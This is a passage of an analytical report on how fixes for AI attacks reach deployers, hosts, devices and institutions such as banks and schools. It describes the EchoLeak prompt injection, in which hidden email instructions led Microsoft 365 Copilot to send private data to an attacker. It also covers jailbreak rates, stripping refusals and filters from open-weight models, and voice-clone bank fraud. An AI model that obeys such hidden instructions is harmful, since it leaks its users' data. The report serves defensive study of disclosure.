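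Amazon does not migrate customers automatically. Once a Bedrock model enters its notice period, new customers cannot adopt it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, which cuts off some forgotten projects early. Models launched before September 2026 follow the older policy in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which keeps each model available for at least 12 months.

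Other companies build services on top of these. Snowflake, which runs data systems for businesses, planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on 1 May 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Anthropic's date was 15 June. Make, a service for building automated workflows without code, kept closer to Anthropic's schedule. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, it told customers that their workflows would fail unless they replaced the retiring models themselves. The person who has to act may therefore be an office worker who set up a workflow a year earlier.

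News doesn't always reach everyone in this chain. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the retirement dates themselves and not to rely on an email. So a researcher who privately warns Anthropic of an attack has reached the company that can retrain the model, but may not have reached any of the firms that would have to install the retrained version.

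### Whether filter updates reach pinned versions

Anthropic can add a new filter to a pinned version on its API, because safety classifiers are among the parts it can change while a model ID and its weights stay the same. It warns that such changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. A deployer who pinned a version to keep its behaviour constant may therefore receive a new filter without a chance to test it first. However, Anthropic does not promise that every new filter will cover every old model.

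OpenAI's safeguards depend on the model. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI runs classifiers for hazardous information on "GPT-5 and forward" and may change the criteria over time. *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra automated safeguards for models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cyberattacks. Neither document covers GPT-4o, an older model that developers can still use until January, though OpenAI may filter it in other ways.

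That limit is reasonable for jailbreaks, since a weaker model is less help to somebody building a weapon or breaking into a network. It is less reasonable for prompt injection, because an old, weak model can still follow instructions hidden in an email and leak whatever files the application lets it read.

A deployer can also keep an old filter. In July 2024 Microsoft introduced a stronger default policy for the OpenAI models it hosts, including a filter against jailbreaks. Microsoft told customers in *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* that new deployments would receive the policy automatically and existing ones would keep their settings. It also lets customers configure all its safety policies. An improvement that arrives as a new default therefore misses applications already running, which are the most likely to be on old models.

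A content filter can change even when a customer's settings don't. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a January 2026 post on a Microsoft support forum, a customer running GPT-4.1 mini reported that the filter was letting through inputs it used to block, although nobody had changed the configuration. One example was a harmless question in Korean about the latest IT news, so Microsoft may have corrected an oversensitive filter. This is only one customer's account, but if it is accurate, an operator can loosen a filter for existing customers as quietly as it can tighten one.

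In the illustration, a working filter matters more than switching models quickly. Suppose the operator's new filter reaches pinned versions after 5 days and blocks 93.6% of attempts, the rate Peng and colleagues measured on altered attacks. Deployers still take 180 days to change models. Without publication, the filter would arrive after 200 days and the switch after 300. Total misuse through these deployers is then about 81 with publication and 206 without it, so the value of publishing is +125 instead of −600. This depends on the filter recognising the attack and on deployers leaving it switched on.

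### Products with their own instructions and tools

An operator's filter may miss an attack that breaks only an application's own rules, and the firm that built the application then has to fix it. If the application runs on the firm's servers, users don't have to do anything, but finding the right change can take a long time.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs that can read its user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot collect private information and send it to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. They discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's security team (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft tried a first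 fix in April, then found related problems in May. According to Information Security Buzz, it fixed the flaw on its servers that month. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June.

SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, told customers they had nothing to install, and said the attack had not affected any of them. The same change protected every user, so there were no stragglers as there were after Heartbleed. But about five months passed between the report and the announcement, compared with five days in the worked example. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called the delay "on the (very) high side".

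Gruss attributed the delay partly to the attack's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack as an extended version of one already seen in "a dozen different products". Both accounts can be true. Developers already knew about this type of attack, but Aim spent about three months studying Copilot to find a sequence that got past its protections, and Microsoft had to close each gap the sequence used.

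The long silence probably did little harm. If no attacker knew the method, there was almost no misuse while it stayed unpublished, and publishing it in January would have exposed every Copilot customer for months. But nobody outside Microsoft can check its statement that customers were unaffected, and an attacker could have found the flaw during that time.

Microsoft's change did not protect other companies' products. Gruss thought that other tools that connect AI to business data, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, could have similar weaknesses, and Aim hoped that its publication would make other vendors "wake up". Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming those vendors, but Vassilev and colleagues agree with Gruss that the cause is the way a model mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. Gruss expects the lasting remedy to be a redesign of either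 the models or the applications built on them. Until then, every builder has to check its own product and restrict what the assistant can read and send.

### Models stored on phones and computers

Some phones and computers run a small model without contacting a server. The model's maker usually sees none of the requests, so it has no records that would reveal an attack, and it cannot put a filter between the user and the model. Any fix has to arrive in an update to the app, the operating system or the model file.

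Fixes for Android phones pass through a particularly long chain of companies and people. Google releases a fix, the phone's manufacturer adapts it, a mobile network may have to approve it, and the owner installs it. In 2015 Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice found, using data from 20,400 devices, that on average 87.7% were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws. Google's own Nexus phones did considerably better than most, so a large part of the delay came from manufacturers and networks.

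The devices received an average of 1.26 updates a year, or one every 290 days. If the updates came at regular intervals and each included every available fix, a fix finished at a random moment would wait an average of about 145 days for the next update.

Antonio Nappa and co-authors (2015) used five years of records from 8.4 million computers to track 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, such as web browsers and document readers. For the typical flaw, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit appeared. Patches reached users sooner in programs that updated themselves. AI tools have since made it much faster to turn a patch into an exploit.

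Nappa and his co-authors also looked at 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The second program's patch typically came 11 days after the first one's, and at worst 118 days after. Many computers ended up with one program fixed and the other still vulnerable. The same could happen on a phone where two apps each carry a copy of the same small model, since updating one app doesn't change the other's copy.

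Both studies are more than ten years old and probably overstate the delay on a new phone. Automatic updates are now common, and a model's maker can deliver it separately from the operating system, without waiting for the phone's manufacturer. Phones that can run a language model also tend to be recent, so they usually still receive updates. That advantage will shrink as these phones age and manufacturers stop supporting them.

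Device owners generally want protection against prompt injection, so automatic updates should work well for delivering it. But someone who uses the model on their phone to get forbidden help can turn updates off, much as someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version.

### Robots, cars and appliances

Fixes can take longer to reach machines that move, because they need safety checks. A factory that updates a robot may have to stop production and check that the robot still moves safely around people. A car with an internet connection can receive updates like a phone, but the manufacturer has to test any change to steering or braking first, and an older car may need a visit to a workshop. Many cheaper devices rely on their owners to install updates, and those owners never look for them.

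One well-documented recent delay concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that takes complete control of four Unitree models over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that the flaws were still in the robots' software on 20 September and that an infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. The researchers said they had emailed the company several times and met "no meaningful engagement", PC Gamer reported. After publication, Unitree said that most fixes were complete and that updates would follow soon, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*. This suggests that publicity prompted the company to act, although it may already have been working on the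 fixes.

Unitree did better in 2026, at least on its own servers. A researcher named Laflamme reported two ways to take control of the company's G1 humanoid, one through the software for its AI chat feature. Part of the problem was a cloud service that gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the check within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward, and Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

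When Laflamme published on 27 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* could not confirm that any release of the robot's built-in software fixed either of the flaws in the robot itself. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* reported that Unitree had released initial updates and advised owners to install them. The two accounts may differ because the second counted the change to the cloud service as an update. Either way, Unitree fixed the cloud service for all its customers but left owners unsure what, if anything, they could install on their robots.

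DJI's robot vacuum cleaners had a similar weakness, mainly in the company's servers. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer building a remote control for his own machine, found he could control about 6,700 others and see their floor plans and live video. DJI released updates, but some concerns remained, including access to video without a security PIN, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

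Most of these were ordinary software flaws, and none was a jailbreak. They are still useful evidence because a corrected AI model would have to reach the same machines by the same route. A maker with no working way to update a robot's Bluetooth software probably can't update the robot's language model either.

Robot makers have been slow to fix security flaws before. In January 2017, two researchers at the security firm IOActive warned six manufacturers about nearly 50 flaws. Months later, only Rethink Robotics had told them of any fixes, according to The Straits Times' *Robot makers 'slow to address hacking risks'*. SoftBank Robotics and Ubtech disputed this and said they had dealt with the problems. The researchers had checked the other manufacturers' software updates for fixes, so they could have missed a change.

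One of the six, Universal Robots, handled a later flaw much better. In 2026 a researcher at Claroty reported a critical weakness in its factory robots through CISA and CERT/CC, and the company released a software update that fixed it. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, nobody had reported attacks using the flaw, but each customer still had to install the update. Universal Robots also told owners to protect their robots' networks, since an attacker has to reach the robot's controller first. G1 owners received comparable advice to restrict Bluetooth and tighten their account settings. Owners can take such steps before a fix exists, but only if they know about the flaw, so publication can still help them when a robot's maker has stopped responding.

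## Open-weight models and the companies that host them

People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can often get a fix but may not want it, unlike robot owners, who usually want a fix but may be unable to get it. Many other people use a copy that a company runs for them, and that company can still act when somebody publishes an attack.

### Why a developer cannot recall released weights

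Downloaded weights work without any contact with the developer, so people can keep using an old model after a safer one is released. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that around the start of 2025 Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest general model hub. Flux, a newer rival, had about 1.1 million. Automated systems probably account for some of these downloads, but the old model was clearly still in use.

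People who have a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. Hugging Face's software for image models includes an optional filter, the Safety Checker, that detects harmful pictures. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected image models whose uploaders advertised them for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict. Of the 1,141 complete models, 45 came with the filter, and the descriptions of eight of those explained how to switch it off. A language model's refusals are part of its weights, not a separate filter, but people can train or edit them away. Wang and colleagues describe a program for sexual role-play that used a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with its refusals removed.

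Changes like these can take little equipment. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a person trains a small add-on file without changing the original weights or involving the company that released them. Hawkins and colleagues found add-ons for imitating real people, some trained on as few as 20 photographs. According to one tutorial, a person could get a result in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

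### What the remaining companies can see and stop

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, finds that the people who make and distribute these images depend on payment processors and on developer platforms such as model hubs. Inference providers and cloud platforms also belong on the list, and each type of company sees a different part of the activity.

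| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | Every request and answer on its servers | A request, a customer's account, or all use of a model on its service | Copies that run elsewhere |
| Cloud platform that rents out machines | The customer's account and computing use, but normally not the requests | The customer's access to the machines | A customer who moves to another platform |
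| Model hub | Files, descriptions, uploaders and download counts | New downloads from its site, and apps that run there | Copies that people already have, or that other hubs hold |
| Payment company | Who receives money, and for what kind of business | Card payments to a host or seller | Free downloads and payments in cryptocurrency |

Much of the detailed evidence below is about image models, especially those that make sexual pictures of people without their consent, and may not fully apply to language models. An add-on that imitates one actress usually has her name in its title, but a language model that will help with a cyberattack can look like any other.

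### Inference providers and cloud platforms

Someone who downloads a model can delete a filter that came with the files, but customers of an inference provider can't delete the provider's filter. Wang and colleagues therefore want API providers and hubs to run their own filters, and they list five existing techniques for image models.

Providers sometimes know about abuse well before they act. An early example involves Civitai, a site where people share image models and can also generate pictures. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the company OctoML received Civitai users' prompts and produced the pictures on Amazon's servers. OctoML executives said that some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies announced new measures after 404 Media's investigation. OctoML could already see the requests, so publicity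 seems to have given it a reason to act rather than new information.

Wang and colleagues searched the catalogues of two services that sell image generation and found 3,930 entries matching models in their collection, all but two of them at Runware. People can use these models without downloading them. The count doesn't measure usage, which neither company discloses. They also didn't test what the services would produce, so a filter may block some of it.

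Hugging Face has a similar role through Spaces, a feature that lets visitors use a model in their web browser. In June 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics asked each of the nine highest-ranked Spaces for editing images to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with one plain request and no jailbreak (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026).

The group then put its own editing app on the site, which recorded requests but made no pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the app received 1,081 submissions in a week and that 73% were sexual, although the app was not labelled as adult. Of the sexual requests, 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited checked their output. Visitors to one image editor may not be typical of Hugging Face's users, but anyone running a real app like this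 would have had the same evidence.

Two days after WIRED covered the findings, a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised concerns about what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children. On 5 August AI Forensics added that it had built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces to find those that can make such images. If a small non-profit can do this from outside, the host can too, and it could repeat the test whenever somebody publishes a new method.

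A cloud platform may act as an inference provider, selling access to a model that it runs, or it may rent out bare machines, in which case the customer decides what to run and whether to filter it. Wang and colleagues found 163 models whose descriptions sent users to cloud services where they could run them. The cloud company can close a customer's account, but it normally learns of a problem only when an outsider reports it.

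### What model hubs remove

A hub can see a model's files and description, but not what people do with the model. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, identify three grounds on which a hub might act: what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model, or what they could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to judge because the title and description often reveal them. Establishing actual or possible misuse takes investigation, which is expensive for a company that hosts a huge number of models.

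Hugging Face had no suitable rules when its first major controversy arrived. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and machine-learning researcher, trained a language model on over 130 million posts from a far-right forum and let it post more than 30,000 messages there. He also put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face. Three days later the chief executive said that it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let people without technical skills run it. The staff eventually blocked access altogether. As the first proposal would have done, a hub can make a model harder to use without deleting it, leaving it available to people who know how to run it.

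The company later wrote a broad content policy. It also lets uploaders require visitors to accept a licence and share contact details before downloading. Uploaders could use those details to warn people who downloaded a model about an attack, though someone planning misuse could give false ones.

A small number of accounts do much of the uploading. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had posted Civitai's celebrity models. One user had posted 975, and about half had posted only one each. Banning the most active accounts would therefore remove many models quickly, but would leave those posted by the many users who uploaded only a few each.

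### Civitai's bans and the copies that survived

By December 2024 Civitai had 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

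Hugging Face prohibited content that its subjects had not agreed to, while Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people but not the models that could make them. An uploader to Civitai who chose non-sexual example pictures therefore broke no rule. Deepfake models made up about 18% of the Civitai models that the team examined and 4% of those on Hugging Face. Part of the gap arises because the Civitai sample contained only LoRA files, the format that most makers of deepfake models use.

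In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and that users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them. They put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, whose written rules already prohibited them. The notice was fair to uploaders, but it gave people who wanted to keep the models time to save them.

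The 5,000 copies equal about a seventh of the number of celebrity models that Civitai had held five months earlier. The archivists probably saved popular models first, so those models may have accounted for a larger share of actual use. Nobody could remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

Wang and colleagues documented a similar case from a few weeks earlier. On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day a large batch of prohibited Civitai models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. By May 2026 the archive offered 997 models that Civitai had removed. The rule change also made little difference to new uploads of prohibited models to Civitai, which fell only from 451 in April 2025 to 446 the next month.

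They define harm broadly, counting any model that advertises something at least one of seven hubs prohibits or restricts, and they count different versions and copies separately. By this measure, they found 23,947 harmful models on eight hubs. About three quarters were for sexual or nude images, many of them legal in many countries, and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property. The total overstates the number of distinct models, but counting copies makes sense in a study of how they spread. The hubs themselves had mirrored about 41% of the collection from other sites.

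The archive depends on other hosts because it holds few files itself and mostly links to copies elsewhere. For 2,099 of its models, Wang and colleagues followed the links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could remove these files regardless of the archive's rules. But Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and about 80% of the collections containing the files had no description or an empty one, so most visitors had nothing to report.

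Deleting whole collections would remove many harmless files. Two collections hold the same 9,982 files, of which Wang and colleagues identified 365, about one in 27, as harmful. To remove only those, a hub would need to recognise each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, so that other hubs can find identical copies. This would have caught many of the re-uploaded files, but it would miss a slightly altered model, because any change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.

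Removal also leaves the general-purpose models in place. Wang and colleagues compared 170 of the harmful models with the 18 models they were built from, using another AI model to rate the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On the subjects the harmful models advertised, they averaged about 3.4 to 3.5, and the original models averaged 3.07. So for many kinds of harmful picture, deleting the specialised model makes the pictures people can generate only modestly less harmful. Pictures of private individuals are an exception, because a general model has probably never learned their faces.

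### Payment companies

Payment companies don't see prompts or model files, but any host that charges users depends on them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai, under pressure from these companies, banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped uploaders from earning money on the likenesses of real people. Civitai still lost its card payments, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

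Civitai banned all models of real people at about the same time. The company partly attributed the ban to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so payment pressure doesn't fully explain it. A competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic models and depictions of celebrities, and named payment processors as the cause.

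Cutting off payments changes what hosts do more than what uploaders do. Tips on all 34,439 celebrity models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, so few people can have uploaded them for the tips. Other sellers depend on the income. Wang and colleagues found one group, with 668 models across three hubs, that had completed 914 paid commissions through ordinary online forms and documents. Payment companies could cut off a business like that even after a hub had deleted its models.

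### Running a model privately

If every host turns a person away, they can still run their own copy of the model. How hard that is depends mainly on the model's size. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on the 24-gigabyte graphics card mentioned earlier. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and needs around 500 gigabytes, or more than 20 such cards, before counting the working memory that a conversation uses. Few individuals own that much equipment, though they can rent it.

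Small models also seem easier to break. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* compares how often eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to plain requests and to the same requests inside known jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the average rise was about 21 percentage points, which implies that the average for the five larger models hardly changed. The benchmark's makers call this result preliminary because they tested so few models. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they recognised the form of a jailbreak or failed to understand the disguised request.

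In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, and were open to the public internet. The count leaves out private copies that outsiders can't reach, which are probably far more numerous, and it doesn't show what the owners use the models for. These open computers weaken the point about hardware, since somebody without a suitable computer might use a stranger's. Their owners are also slow defenders, since someone who has left a server open by mistake is unlikely to be reading about jailbreaks.

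For most people, a host is still the practical way to use the largest models. The host's filter matters a great deal because some of these models have little resistance to attacks on their own. For example, attacks on DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded almost every time in Barton-Cooper's test of 23 models.

### How much misuse has to pass through hosts

Suppose an attack works on an open-weight model that some people use through hosts and others run privately. As in the earlier illustration, there is 1 misuse per day without publication (u), publication adds 4 per day (v), and the period is one year. The hosts block the attack after 10 days if it is published, but do nothing all year if it isn't. People who run private copies never act in either case.

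For misuse through hosts, publication replaces 365 days at 1 per day with 10 days at 5 per day, so its value is 365 − 50 = +315. For private copies its value is −1,460, as for open weights in the earlier illustration. If h is the share of misuse that passes through hosts, then:

Net value = 315 × h − 1,460 × (1 − h)

This is positive only when h is above 1,460/1,775, or about 82%. Only hosts that act count towards the 82%, so a host that ignores the attack for a year is no better than a private copy.

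The threshold assumes that people give up when a host blocks them. If some of them move to private copies and carry on at 5 per day, the gain shrinks quickly:

| Share of misuse through hosts | Nobody moves | 10% of blocked misuse moves | 20% of blocked misuse moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −40 | −182 | −324 |
| 90% | +138 | −22 | −182 |
| 100% | +315 | +138 | −40 |

Publishing does net good only if hosts actually end more than 82% of misuse. Even if all misuse began at hosts, publishing would do net harm once about 18% of it moved to private copies. A filter that lets through one attempt in ten lowers the share ended by as much as one blocked user in ten moving to a private copy.

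The example is harsh for most jailbreaks, since skilled people who hold the weights gain little from one. If v is 0.5 for private copies and 4 for hosts, the threshold falls from 82% to about 37%, before anybody moves. The original example fits a published method for removing safeguards, which mainly helps people who hold the weights. Hosts can refuse to run the altered models, but they can't stop people from making them.

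Moving also takes effort, and the decoy app suggests that much misuse comes from people who want a result in a browser. They are less likely than Civitai's archivists to set up a model at home. But the archivists also put the models they saved on another hub, where people with no technical skill could still reach them easily.

### Arguments over using hosts as defenders

Companies that host open-weight models are attractive defenders because they are far fewer than the people and organizations that have copies of the models, and researchers can find out how to contact them. Most objections concern what hosts would have to see and who would decide what they block.

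An inference provider has to examine requests to filter them, even if only software processes them. Some customers choose open-weight models to keep medical records or business plans away from an outside company. If providers respond to each published attack by storing and reading more conversations, some of those customers will switch to running private copies, which have no filter to protect them from prompt injection. A provider can make this less likely by checking requests automatically and keeping only the ones that trigger the filter, but customers have to trust that it does so.

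The same file can also serve attackers and researchers. One user objected to the blocking of GPT-4chan because "a model is a tool", and a model that writes hateful posts could help people build a detector for them. GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, faced this problem in 2021 when it removed code demonstrating an attack that hacking groups were already using against Microsoft's email servers. Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and partly because publishing such code after a patch is normal practice. GitHub's first draft of a new policy would have removed malware that supported ongoing attacks. The final version focused on attackers using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

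GitHub's narrower rule would also suit hubs that hold collections of jailbreaks, which defenders need to test filters. It works less well for a model whose only advertised purpose is to make fake nude images of a named woman, because such a model is made for abuse and its research value is hard to see.

Enforcement has been erratic even where the rules are clear. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests in which Civitai users offered payment for models and images between October 2023 and January 2025. They found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people. Civitai's rules forbade sexual deepfakes, but 24 of these requests included example images that its own system had rated as adult, so the site already had the information it needed to find them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake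 porn* contrasts Hugging Face's hosting of models that make deepfake pornography with an article in which the company's executives had called for an end to it.

Civitai did better where it checked in advance. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making sexual images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for realistic pictures of minors. But Wang and colleagues, who also included drawn styles and seven other hubs, labelled 1,105 models as sexualising minors.

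Uploaders can evade or exploit automatic checks. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised prohibited words with symbols or odd spellings. A few uploaders filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases so that stricter sites would remove unauthorised copies.

Hosts also remove things that many people would want to keep. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that could make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. According to Gorwa and Veale, its staff cited the licence of an underlying component, which prohibited political activities. The company first hid the source of the request and later said that it came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the Chinese government was involved. Hugging Face enforces whatever licence an uploader attaches, so it may remove political satire because of terms that a private party wrote.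 GitHub had received a similar demand from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

Payment companies are further from the models and don't answer to the people who use them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls these companies the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade association, says that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey reported being banned by Stripe, while Stripe took payments for abusive AI sites. The association represents people who lose from such bans, but its complaint doesn't depend on the exact figure. A payment company's power doesn't reduce harm if the company blocks legal businesses and serves illegal ones.

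These objections are weakest when a host acts on a specific, published attack that people are already using through its service, because this needs little new monitoring and outsiders can check the reason. They are strongest when a host guesses what a model might someday do. Hosts could also publish what they removed and why. Hugging Face keeps a public list of takedown requests, though it had only ten entries in November 2023, and parts of the Xi Jinping request were blacked out.

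The law has left most of these choices to the companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its main duties only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale think Hugging Face was probably much smaller. They point out that a model hub is used by a fairly small number of developers, each of whom may serve many people, so its visitor count is a poor measure of how far a harmful model can spread.

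## Attacks that banks, schools, laboratories and other institutions must defend against

If a model hub deletes a voice-cloning model, a bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity is still exposed to every other cloning program, and only the bank can change how it verifies customers. In cases like this, the weakness lies in how an institution works, so no AI developer can fix it alone.

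Shevlane and Dafoe expected institutions' weaknesses to be harder to fix than software flaws, because these weaknesses are often useful habits, such as trusting a familiar voice.

They also reject the idea that researchers can just warn society about fake text. People who learn to distrust what they read may also distrust what is true, and telling them to decide for themselves does little good if they can't tell real text from fake. Still, their claim is about averages, and they expect some technical, institutional or behavioural response to work in many cases. The response can vary widely, as it does for voice checks, coursework, DNA orders and software flaws found by AI.

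### Voice checks at banks

Some banks let telephone customers prove who they are by speaking a set phrase, which software compares with an earlier recording. In 2017, before voice cloning became cheap, the BBC reported that a journalist's twin brother had imitated his voice and got into his HSBC account on the eighth attempt.

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Motherboard, cloned his own voice with a commercial AI service and used it to get into his Lloyds Bank account. It took several tries, and he also had to give his date of birth. Weeks later a Guardian Australia journalist phoned Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, and got into his own account using his customer number and a voice clone trained on about four minutes of his speech.

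Banks can add software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked systems with this protection in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023). They beat the weaker systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. They succeeded against Amazon's call-centre service 10% of the time with a single four-second attack, and over 40% of the time in less than 30 seconds. So a bank with a good detector would still need another check.

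The wider industry learned of the problem from public warnings. In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to the heads of several large banks to ask how they protected customers from cloned voices. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second recording. The company withheld the tool from general release and recommended that institutions phase out voice checks for bank accounts. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, issued an alert about fraud that uses AI-generated media.

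None of these warnings set a deadline for banks to drop the method. Lloyds had told Cox that its voice check was optional and more secure than asking customers for personal details. In November 2024, 21 months after his report, a BBC journalist played a clone of her own voice to Santander and to Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, and both accepted it. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums. Banks that dropped the check are much harder to find, since a bank has little reason to announce that its security was weak.

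Lloyds had reason to doubt the alternatives. Criminals can buy stolen dates of birth and addresses, so going back to asking for them might make a bank's customers less safe. Approval through the bank's own app is stronger, but it shuts out customers without a smartphone. The demonstrations may also have looked less urgent than they were because the journalists were breaking into their own accounts and already knew the other details.

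A few suppliers, such as Microsoft's Nuance, sell voice identity checks to many organisations, so a researcher could warn them privately. The suppliers can improve their detectors, but they have no patch that makes a voice reliable proof of identity again, so each bank still has to decide how far to trust the results.

### AI-written coursework

Students did not need published research to learn that a chatbot could write their essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and teachers heard about it from the news and from their students. Each school system and university, and often each teacher, then chose a response.

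New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May. The ban could not have done much to stop students from using ChatGPT for homework, since they could use it at home.

Accurate detection software could have let schools keep their old assignments, but the early tools were poor. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector it released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, that detector would catch 26 of them and also flag the essays of 81 honest students, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

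Other tools had similar trouble. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) compared 14 and found none that reached 80% accuracy. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, though they rarely misjudged essays by American schoolchildren. They probably flagged the test essays because the wording was simple and predictable.

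Many universities already used Turnitin's plagiarism software, so Turnitin could reach them all at once. It switched on an AI detector for more than 10,000 institutions on 4 April 2023, 125 days after ChatGPT's release. It said the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of essays. Vanderbilt University calculated that, even at 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022, and it disabled the tool in August 2023. A plagiarism report shows the source that a student copied, but an AI detector gives only an estimate, so an innocent student has little evidence to rebut.

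Schools that rejected AI-text detectors in 2023 have a reason to test them again, because the detectors have improved. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that, on most texts, the best commercial detector they tested almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human. Detectors won't catch a student who takes the argument from a chatbot and writes the sentences alone.

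Human markers also miss AI-written work. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to the university's unsupervised exams under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of them, and the AI submissions earned grades that were on average about half a degree class higher than those of real students.

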